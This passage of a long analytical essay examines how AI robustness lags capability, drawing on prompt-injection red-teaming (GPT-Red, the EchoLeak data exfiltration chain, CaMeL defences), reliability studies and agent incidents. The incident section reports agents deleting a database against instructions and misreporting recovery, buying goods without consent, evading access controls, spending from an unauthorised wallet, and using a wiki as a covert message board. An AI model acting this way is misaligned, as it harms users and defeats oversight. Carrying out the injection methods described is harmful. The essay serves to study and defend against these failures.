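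GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation of the agent, then used its best attack on the real one. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the agent, which partly answers the complaint that automated attackers succeed only because they train on the same system they are tested on. However, it had a close simulation to practise on, which a real attacker might have to build.

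To make its products more robust, OpenAI had GPT-Red generate attacks and trained GPT-5.6 to resist them. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker's text goes straight to the model instead of arriving in a document or web page. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one type of direct attack that worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

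The results are less precise for indirect injections, which are hidden in what an agent reads. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several of its tests involving web browsing and developer tools. The failure rate on these tests could therefore be as high as 3%, or 60 times the rate for direct injections. The comparison is rough because the tests use different attacks, but an agent's user has most reason to worry about indirect attacks.

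### Is the gap closing?

A hopeful reader could conclude from these results that the gap between capability and robustness has narrowed, at least for these attacks, because models became more robust as they became more capable. At the start of 2026, 200 attempts were enough to break a leading computer-use agent in nearly four-fifths of cases. By September, the same number of attempts broke a newer one in two of 14 scenarios. Fable 5.1 resisted 99% of attackers who had 15 attempts each and used attacks that had worked on other models. OpenAI says each of its recent models has been more robust than the last.

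The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes another encouraging case, in which about 6,000 attacks on an agent all failed. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of succeeding, the chance of 6,000 failures in a row would be about 5%, so the true rate for that crowd was probably below 0.05%. But a crowd's attempts are not independent, because many people try the same well-known tricks. This makes the result a much weaker test than 6,000 different attacks would have been.

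The less hopeful reading is that companies have closed the gap only for the attacks they trained against. The most direct evidence is GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, it made one-sixth as many errors as the company's best model of four months earlier, nearly eliminating such failures. On Gray Swan's July test, which OpenAI did not design, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The Gray Swan figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and the two tests measure different kinds of injection, but the contrast is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

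OpenAI got the 0.05% figure by testing GPT-5.6 against the same attacker it used in training, though in scenarios it had held out. KataGo also held up well against the attackers used in its training, but a new attacker could still beat it when it didn't search deeply. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report the equivalent test for GPT-5.6, which would be to train a new attacker against the finished model. The closest equivalent for Claude is Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade, which raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 more than thirtyfold.

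More attack data may not help, either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. The suggested reason is that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times. This could happen with data from the Dziemian competition, which included 63 almost identical successful attacks, all from one person or a handful of people. Training on them would teach an agent to resist one template. GPT-Red's training may avoid this problem, since its attacker stops earning rewards for repeating an attack once the defenders have learned to resist it.

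On balance, the evidence supports a view between the two readings. Models have become much harder to attack with existing methods, and some of the improvement carries over to scenarios that developers did not train on. This has practical value because attacks now require more resources. An amateur with 15 attempts will usually fail against Fable 5.1, and few criminals can afford to train their own GPT-Red. But in the coding tests, a better attacker undid most of the apparent progress, and attackers improve as AI does. Building GPT-Red took an enormous training run in 2026, but a few years later the same company may be selling a model that can do the same job.

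Evidence on the newest models is still limited. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the security company PromptArmor built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known test has broken. PromptArmor sells security research and has an interest in finding weaknesses, so the result deserves some caution. But a single working attack is enough to refute a claim of perfect robustness. Better evidence may come from a three-week contest that Gray Swan is running with several AI companies. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, participants compete for large prizes by attacking agents in the form that companies deploy.

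The hopeful reading would be much more convincing if a new attacker, with plenty of computation and no part in the model's training, made thousands of attempts and failed every time. Fable 5.1's record of no failures in the 2,826 coding requests it answered itself is a step in that direction. Gray Swan would have to run the same attacks with the filters off to find out whether that record holds up.

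### Limiting the damage when the model is fooled

A company can add safeguards so that it doesn't have to rely on its model to resist every attack. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's browser agents, probes inspect incoming content and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. In the September browser test, attackers made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios and never succeeded against Fable 5.1 in auto mode. Without these safeguards, they succeeded in 2.6% of attempts.

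That is a good result against a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic developed them by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones. An attacker who knew about the probes would try to write an injection that they wouldn't recognize. Probes and classifiers are also trained models, with their own gaps between capability and robustness. In the coding test, where the attacker was stronger, Fable 5.1 with probes still failed in 12.8% of attempts and in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

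Dziemian and colleagues argue that agents also need designs that keep untrusted material from controlling what they do. The best-known such design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads the untrusted material but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs this program and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can block, for example, an attempt to send a private file to an address found in a stranger's email.

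In the example of the urgent emails, the first model would write a plan to fetch the emails, have the second model pick out the urgent ones, and show the result to the user. The second model reads the advertisement only after the plan is complete, and it can't add steps to the plan. Because the plan has no step for marking emails as read, the deadline message will not be marked as read, however persuasive the advertisement's instruction is. This protection doesn't depend on how robust either model is or on whether it understands what it reads.

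Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. A business might accept losing one in twelve of the tasks an agent could otherwise complete in exchange for that guarantee. The loss is likely to be larger for agents that can't plan ahead. A user who asks an agent to "do whatever my manager's email says" wants the email to determine what the agent does, and an agent that operates a computer through its screen often has to see one page before it can decide what to click next. Someone also has to write the rules about which information may go where, and if people are interrupted too often for approval, they will be tempted to approve everything.

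The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what it tells the user. The second model still reads the advertisement and can follow the instruction to leave the deadline out of its list of urgent emails. The summary would then be wrong, though the email about the deadline would stay unread in the inbox, where the user might notice it.

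## Reliability measurements with no attacker

An agent can leave an urgent deadline out of a summary even when nobody has tampered with the inbox. Measurements from 2026 suggest that making models more capable only partly prevents such mistakes.

A single success rate can hide how reliable an agent is. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts but has only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. One success is enough for an attacker, but someone who has an agent pay invoices every day needs it to succeed every time.

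Models can rank differently on average score and on consistency. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave coding agents engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 also solved more tasks at least once (47 to 36), but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks on all five runs (15 to 9). Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on individual tasks, yet its overall score varied least between runs of the benchmark, because good and bad runs on different tasks cancelled out.

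### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to measure the trend. The researchers, all at Princeton University, used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

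They calculated twelve metrics under four headings. For consistency, they ran every task five times and compared the results, the agent's actions and the resources it used. For robustness, they reworded each task in five ways, gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as the format of dates. For predictability, they asked the agent how confident it was after each task and checked this against the result. For safety, they had a language model look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity, and rate how serious each violation was.

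Rabanser and colleagues use "robustness" only for ordinary disturbances like these. They exclude adversarial attacks, so a model could get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

Their main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that agents may have more ways to fail on GAIA's open-ended tasks.

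### What the consistency score rewards

If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0 for consistency, because nobody can predict whether it will succeed on the next attempt. One that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds 99% of the time scores 0.96. An agent that always fails scores 1, because it gets the same result every time.

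The researchers average this score over all the tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can get different averages. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. The first agent is much more useful because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

But the score can also fall as an agent gets better. Suppose a model always fails at a task and its successor succeeds half the time. Consistency drops from 1 to 0, though almost anyone would prefer the successor. This might partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found smaller models to be at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest instead that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

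Some critics object that reliability is redundant once a system is capable enough, and they have a point about this metric. If average accuracy is *a*, and *a* is at least one half, average consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². An agent with 99% accuracy must therefore score at least 0.96 in ordinary use, though accuracy sets no such limit on failures under attack. At 75% accuracy, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.25, and the measured scores were low for every model.

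### Why the overall average leaves out safety

The safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, although with 1,000 customers a day it would commit ten serious violations a day. If it scored 0.70 on each of the other three headings, averaging in safety would raise its overall score from 0.70 to 0.77.

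Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate for this reason. They treat it as a matter of rare, severe events, and don't let good results elsewhere offset a decline in it. The US aviation regulator similarly sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Even a separate safety score obscures how often violations occur and how severe they are, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. The researchers therefore report frequency and severity separately as well.

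### Ceilings and real improvements

Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with tool failures and changed formats. Those scores couldn't rise much, so some of the flat trend is an artefact of the tests. This can't account for most of the trend, because the two metrics make up only two-ninths of the overall score and consistency had plenty of room to improve.

The ceilings may also be due to the mildness of the disturbances. *Claw-Eval* (2026) caused up to 60% of an agent's calls to outside services to fail or stall. Models could still usually complete a task at least once in three tries, but they completed it all three times far less often. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, which held up best, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 percentage points.

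*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) put hazards in the agent's surroundings and compared the results with those on hazard-free twins of the same tasks. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. They lost nearly twice as many percentage points as the five weakest, but they also had more successes to lose, and they kept about half of them, which was close to the average for all 16 models. Most of the loss was a loss of capability, which a developer could not fix by having the agent try again. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved 93% of the twins in one attempt but only 44% of the hazardous versions even when the best of four attempts counted.

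Some kinds of reliability have clearly improved with capability. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models break rules much less often and that their stated confidence matches their success rate more closely. Models that reason before answering are generally more reliable, though their accuracy has improved more than their reliability.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at it than older ones.

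Models also differ widely in how well they handle reworded requests. The metric for this divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so gains on some tasks can hide losses on others. If rewording makes a model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the score is still perfect.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in a way that shows how much shorter tasks must be for an AI agent to complete them more reliably. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first estimate how long skilled people take to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They then run an agent six times on each task and fit a curve relating its success rate to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent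 will succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times in five. Both horizons are in human working time, and the agent is usually much faster.

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured 50% horizon, about 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker on tasks requiring judgement. When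 models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

A model can be reliable on some tasks at its 50% horizon and consistently fail others of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which group a task belonged to could rely on GPT-5 much more than the 50% figure suggests.

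### What a 12-hour horizon implies at 99%

METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a mistake in its design, even a perfect agent will score only 99%.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a simple way to estimate it. He supposes that a task is a chain of small steps, that failing at any step ruins the whole task, and that the chance of failing is the same for each minute of human working time. Success then declines the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, a 25% chance of completing a 24-hour task, and so on. The horizon for any success rate p is

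T(p) = T(50%) × ln p / ln 0.5.

At an 80% success rate the multiplier is 0.322, so a 12-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 3.9 hours. At 99% the multiplier is about 0.0145, which leaves about 10 minutes. Each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten, so at 99.9% it is about one minute.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for two later models. OpenAI's o3 had horizons of 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, and GPT-5 had horizons of 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. At GPT-5's ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours.

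Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who found that every model's failure rate falls as a task proceeds. This could happen simply because tasks differ in difficulty, so that agents fail early at the hard ones and the attempts still under way are mostly at easier ones. Hamilton's model adds a parameter k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls. For AI agents, k is around 0.6. The multiplier in the formula is then raised to the power 1/k, which gives these horizons for an agent that has 12 hours at 50%:

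| Success rate required | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The measured ratios at 80% lie between the two columns. At 99%, the horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord reports that it gives a horizon 20 times as long. He concludes that nobody knows the true figure, although much useful work requires at least 99% reliability.

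Even the 80% horizons are uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 all fall in that range, so a small change in success rate would move them a long way. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

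### Growing at the same rate, with a delay

In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This trend and the Princeton finding that reliability has barely improved can both hold, because they measure different things. On Ord's first model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon fails at a one-hour task 5.6% of the time, and one with a 24-hour horizon fails 2.8% of the time. Failures on the same one-hour task therefore halve with each doubling of the horizon, but the failure rate stays at 50% if each new agent is given the longest task it can manage half the time.

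An agent can do a task occasionally long before it can do it dependably. Ord estimates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives, the delay is about two years. A company that deploys an agent as soon as it can do a job at all is using it during that delay.

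For ordinary reliability, then, one forecast with a fixed delay might be enough. Premise 3 says that capability and robustness need separate forecasts, and this result counts against extending it to failures without an attacker. It doesn't affect the premise itself, because METR's tasks contain no adversary, and equally capable models differed by a factor of eight in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection.

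### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, and METR found that agents did worse when tasks were messier and when people judged the work as a whole. METR also measured how long tasks take humans by timing people new to the project, who are slower than the employees an agent might replace.

Companies have begun to publish results from their own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. Naam's figures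 imply that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. METR did not measure those models, and the estimates are extrapolated from another index of capability, so the ratios could be very inaccurate.

If OpenAI's agents complete almost half of two-to-four-hour tasks but reach 80% success only on 12-minute ones, requiring higher reliability shortens the tasks they can handle far more in real work than on METR's benchmark. Some of this difference could be due to requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, however short the tasks were.

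Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose significantly and agents' confidence matched their results better, because errors in the answer key had caused some correct work to be graded as wrong. They also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and the same models might have been more reliable with another. But in the newest evidence from real work, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from that research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

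## Incidents in deployed systems

Premise 2 of the argument is that deployed systems face optimizing adversaries. Red-team tests measure how easily an attacker could make an agent fail, but only events outside the laboratory can show whether anyone malicious tries. Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 support the premise to different degrees.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open, including emails from strangers. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information by sending an employee one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The outsider needed no account with the victim's company, and the employee did not have to click on anything. When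 the employee next asked Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the email's hidden instructions. It would then put the confidential information into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send it to the attacker.

Three safeguards failed. A classifier for detecting prompt injections missed this one because the email read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in one particular way. The rule limiting which websites the program could contact allowed a Microsoft service that could be used to reach other sites. The classifier failed for lack of robustness, and so did Copilot when it followed the email's instructions. The other two safeguards had ordinary software flaws, and fixing either flaw would have stopped the data from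 leaving automatically.

The Aim researchers looked for a way past each safeguard that stopped them, as a criminal would. But they reported the flaw to Microsoft, which finished fixing it in May 2025, a month before they published. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" a prompt injection to extract data from a commercial product, but the only people known to have done so are the researchers who found the flaw. The absence of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because the email told Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft had a better chance of noticing, since the stolen data passed through one of its own services.

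Reddy and Gujral remark in passing that language models do not "understand" the text they retrieve. They advise companies to separate outside text from internal documents, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and restrict which sites the software can contact. These measures would be just as useful if the model did understand the text.

### The demonstrations of July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within about ten days in July 2026. One target was Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was real, so the maker of another extension the user had installed could fake one. Manifold Security, the firm that found the flaw, rated it high severity,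 and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

A perfectly robust language model would have failed in the same way, because the faked request looked just like a real one from the user. Constantin argues that all four demonstrations have the same flaw, in that a model's mistakes become exploitable once it has access to someone's accounts and the power to act. In the Chrome case, though, the mistake was in the program around the model. The severity is also debatable, because Manifold assigned the rating itself and an attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer.

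### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, possibly the largest financial theft ever. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describe the exchange's own investigation. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, held several rounds of interviews and sent a coding test that contained malicious software.

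On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the computers of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start moving money. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first transfer. Binance had to work out how to revoke their access during the attack, which slowed its response. Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion.

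The FBI blames the attack on TraderTraitor, a hacking group backed by the North Korean state, but North Korea denies responsibility. Whoever the attackers were, they fit the definition of an optimizing adversary because they worked on one target for five months and learned from a breach that Binance had caught.

People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs the cybersecurity company Cybore, said that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's AI, and that nothing else they did required a model (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, instead emphasised the attackers' own AI, telling the Oxford Union that AI was helping the people behind these hacks (Ingham, 2026, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*). Both could be right, because AI may make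 it cheaper to run a fake recruitment campaign that patient criminals could have managed without it.

How the attackers used the internal tool matters more for premise 2. They may have tricked it, as in a prompt injection, or they may have given it orders from the computer of an employee it was supposed to obey. In the second case, the tool worked as designed and a more robust model would have made no difference. Greig and Constantin do not establish which happened.

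EchoLeak fooled a model, but no criminal is known to have used it. Criminals did carry out the Binance theft, perhaps without fooling a model. Premise 2 requires only that adversaries turn up, and they clearly do for a company that holds billions. Outsiders also reached Binance's internal tool as soon as they controlled one employee's computer. That weakens an exception to the premise, since tools used only by trusted employees had seemed the safest case.

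### Failures without an attacker

Agents also do damage when nobody is attacking them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing, and then wrongly told him he could not get the data back. Earlier that year, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43 without asking, although OpenAI had designed it to check with the user before buying anything.

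Better resistance to attack does not prevent such failures. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections. But it deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent in July 2026, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports.

OpenAI has published 19 cases in which its agents did things nobody had authorised. The cases are listed on a page it set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting around the controls that had blocked it. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it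 to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

Many of these events happened before release. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that six of OpenAI's cases involved unreleased models in training or evaluation. But a model in training can still reach other people's systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a hacking exercise in which Anthropic told Claude it had no internet access. Claude did have access, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

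These cases may have had an adversary after all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks OpenAI's agents may have learned to cheat because automated graders had rewarded cheating they failed to detect. The grader in the hospital case did mark some of the model's responses as correct. If Bengio is right, the training process was the adversary, optimizing against a grader with poor robustness, just as when a chatbot learns to exploit a reward model.

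### What incident reports leave out

Nobody can calculate an attack success rate from a list of incidents, because hardly anyone publishes the number of attacks that failed. Binance is a partial exception, as Greig reports that Binance stopped 57 attempts by North Korean hackers in 2026. If the theft counts as one more attempt, Binance stopped 98% of them and still lost billions. This figure leaves out any attempts that Binance never noticed. It also describes the whole company's defences, so attacks on the AI tool alone might have had a very different success rate.

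For the same reason, a growing list of incidents is poor evidence that systems are getting worse. If reported incidents double in a year when people use agents ten times as much, the number of reports per use has fallen by 80%.

Companies also choose which incidents to report. From about mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, which they used as a private message board for roughly two months (Fortune, 2026). The public learned of this from outside researchers. OpenAI had decided not to disclose the case because it resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. US Representative Pat Ryan said OpenAI had refused to tell him and a colleague whether it knew of other cases like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may also not have known about some cases when they happened.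 It found out about the wallet payment in September, almost three months later.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how strongly disclosure affects incident counts. Of the 24 incidents it took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it published more detail, not because its agents misbehave more often. Similarly, the lack of incidents from Google is little evidence that its agents never misbehave.

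EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers that proved an attack was possible, so counting it as a crime would exaggerate how often criminals attack AI systems. A count of known crimes alone would probably be too low, because successful criminals have every reason to keep quiet. Better records would settle some of these questions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what information companies should keep for investigators. For instance, a log of the instructions that Binance's tool received might show whether the attackers had tricked it.

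### Does brittleness limit the danger?

Some people find the brittleness of AI systems reassuring because they expect a brittle system to fail before it can do much harm. This reasoning has some merit for harm that takes many steps. In Ord's simplest model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has only a 6% chance of completing a 48-hour task, so an agent carrying out a long criminal plan would probably make a mistake somewhere. People might also be able to stop a dangerous system by tricking it, much as an amateur can beat KataGo with the ring attack.

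However, a lot of harm takes only one step. Replit's agent deleted the database with a single mistake. The protection also weakens as agents improve, and some are already persistent enough to get around a website's access controls or keep editing a wiki for two months.

The objection also wrongly assumes that a system stops when it fails. A fuse fails safely because it cuts off the current, but Copilot failed by carrying out a stranger's instructions. It competently found the sensitive information and added it to the answer. A less capable assistant would have been less useful to a thief. Engineers can make some failures safe, for example by having an agent stop and ask before it deletes anything, but brittleness alone does not make failures safe.

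Obvious brittleness protects people, because they don't give important work to a system that keeps breaking. A gap between capability and robustness is hard to see in ordinary use, so companies give a system access to their files before they know about the gap. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, months before anyone found the EchoLeak vulnerability.

### Who is in danger

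Who is at risk depends on both capability and robustness.

| | Low robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Users, and anyone whose data or money the system can reach | Anyone who would be harmed by what the system is working towards |
| Low capability | Anyone exposed through the access the system has | People who rely on it for things it can't do |

Before the fix, Copilot was highly capable but not very robust. The attacker could use its ability to search a company's files, which put the company and its clients in danger.

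A customer-service program that can issue refunds may be neither capable nor robust. Anyone who finds the right words can take the company's money, and the losses depend more on how much the program is allowed to refund than on how capable it is. If it can also read customer records, customers are at risk too.

A telephone menu with five fixed options has low capability and high robustness. Callers can't make it do anything outside those options, but someone with an urgent problem that fits none of them may not get help in time.

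Outsiders can do little to a system that is both capable and robust, so the danger depends on what the system is used for or has learned to pursue. If TraderTraitor had a hacking agent that nobody could trick, the agent's robustness would protect the thieves from their victims' defences. A bad goal can also come from training. Nobody tricked OpenAI's model into spending a stranger's money, so making it harder to trick would not have helped. A more robust grader might have helped, if Bengio is right about how such behaviour arises. Robustness can even make a bad goal more dangerous, because the system may also resist people trying to stop it.

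Calling the system "mindless" changes none of this. Everyone agrees that the telephone menu and the refund program are mindless, and they can still do harm. If Copilot is mindless too, the thief gets the same files. A system that pursues a bad goal can also be dangerous without a mind, even though having a goal sounds like having one. It only has to keep finding ways to reach the same result, as OpenAI's model did when the government website blocked it. A guided missile does this without a mind when it corrects its course to hit a moving target.

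## Forecasts and scaling studies

Premise 3 of the argument is that capability and robustness can change at different rates, so each needs its own forecast. In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest that tested this on a small scale. Between 60 and 70 people used the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

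Three of the benchmarks measured capability. MATH contains competition maths problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, and Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The fourth measured robustness by the share of CIFAR-10 photographs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker can alter each pixel slightly.

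| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Forecast for June 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | – | – |

In the first year, progress fell short of the forecast only on the robustness benchmark. The 2023 forecasts are Hypermind's medians from July 2022, which Steinhardt quotes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). His review of the second year, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), covers only MATH and MMLU.

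Forecasts were off by much less for robustness than for mathematics. In 2021, forecasters expected MATH scores to reach 52% in June 2025, but the best system came within two points of that by June 2022, three years early. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, report that the record accuracy on adversarially attacked CIFAR-10 images in 2023 was 70.69% and then 71.07%. Robustness therefore reached the level forecast for June 2022 between six and eighteen months late.

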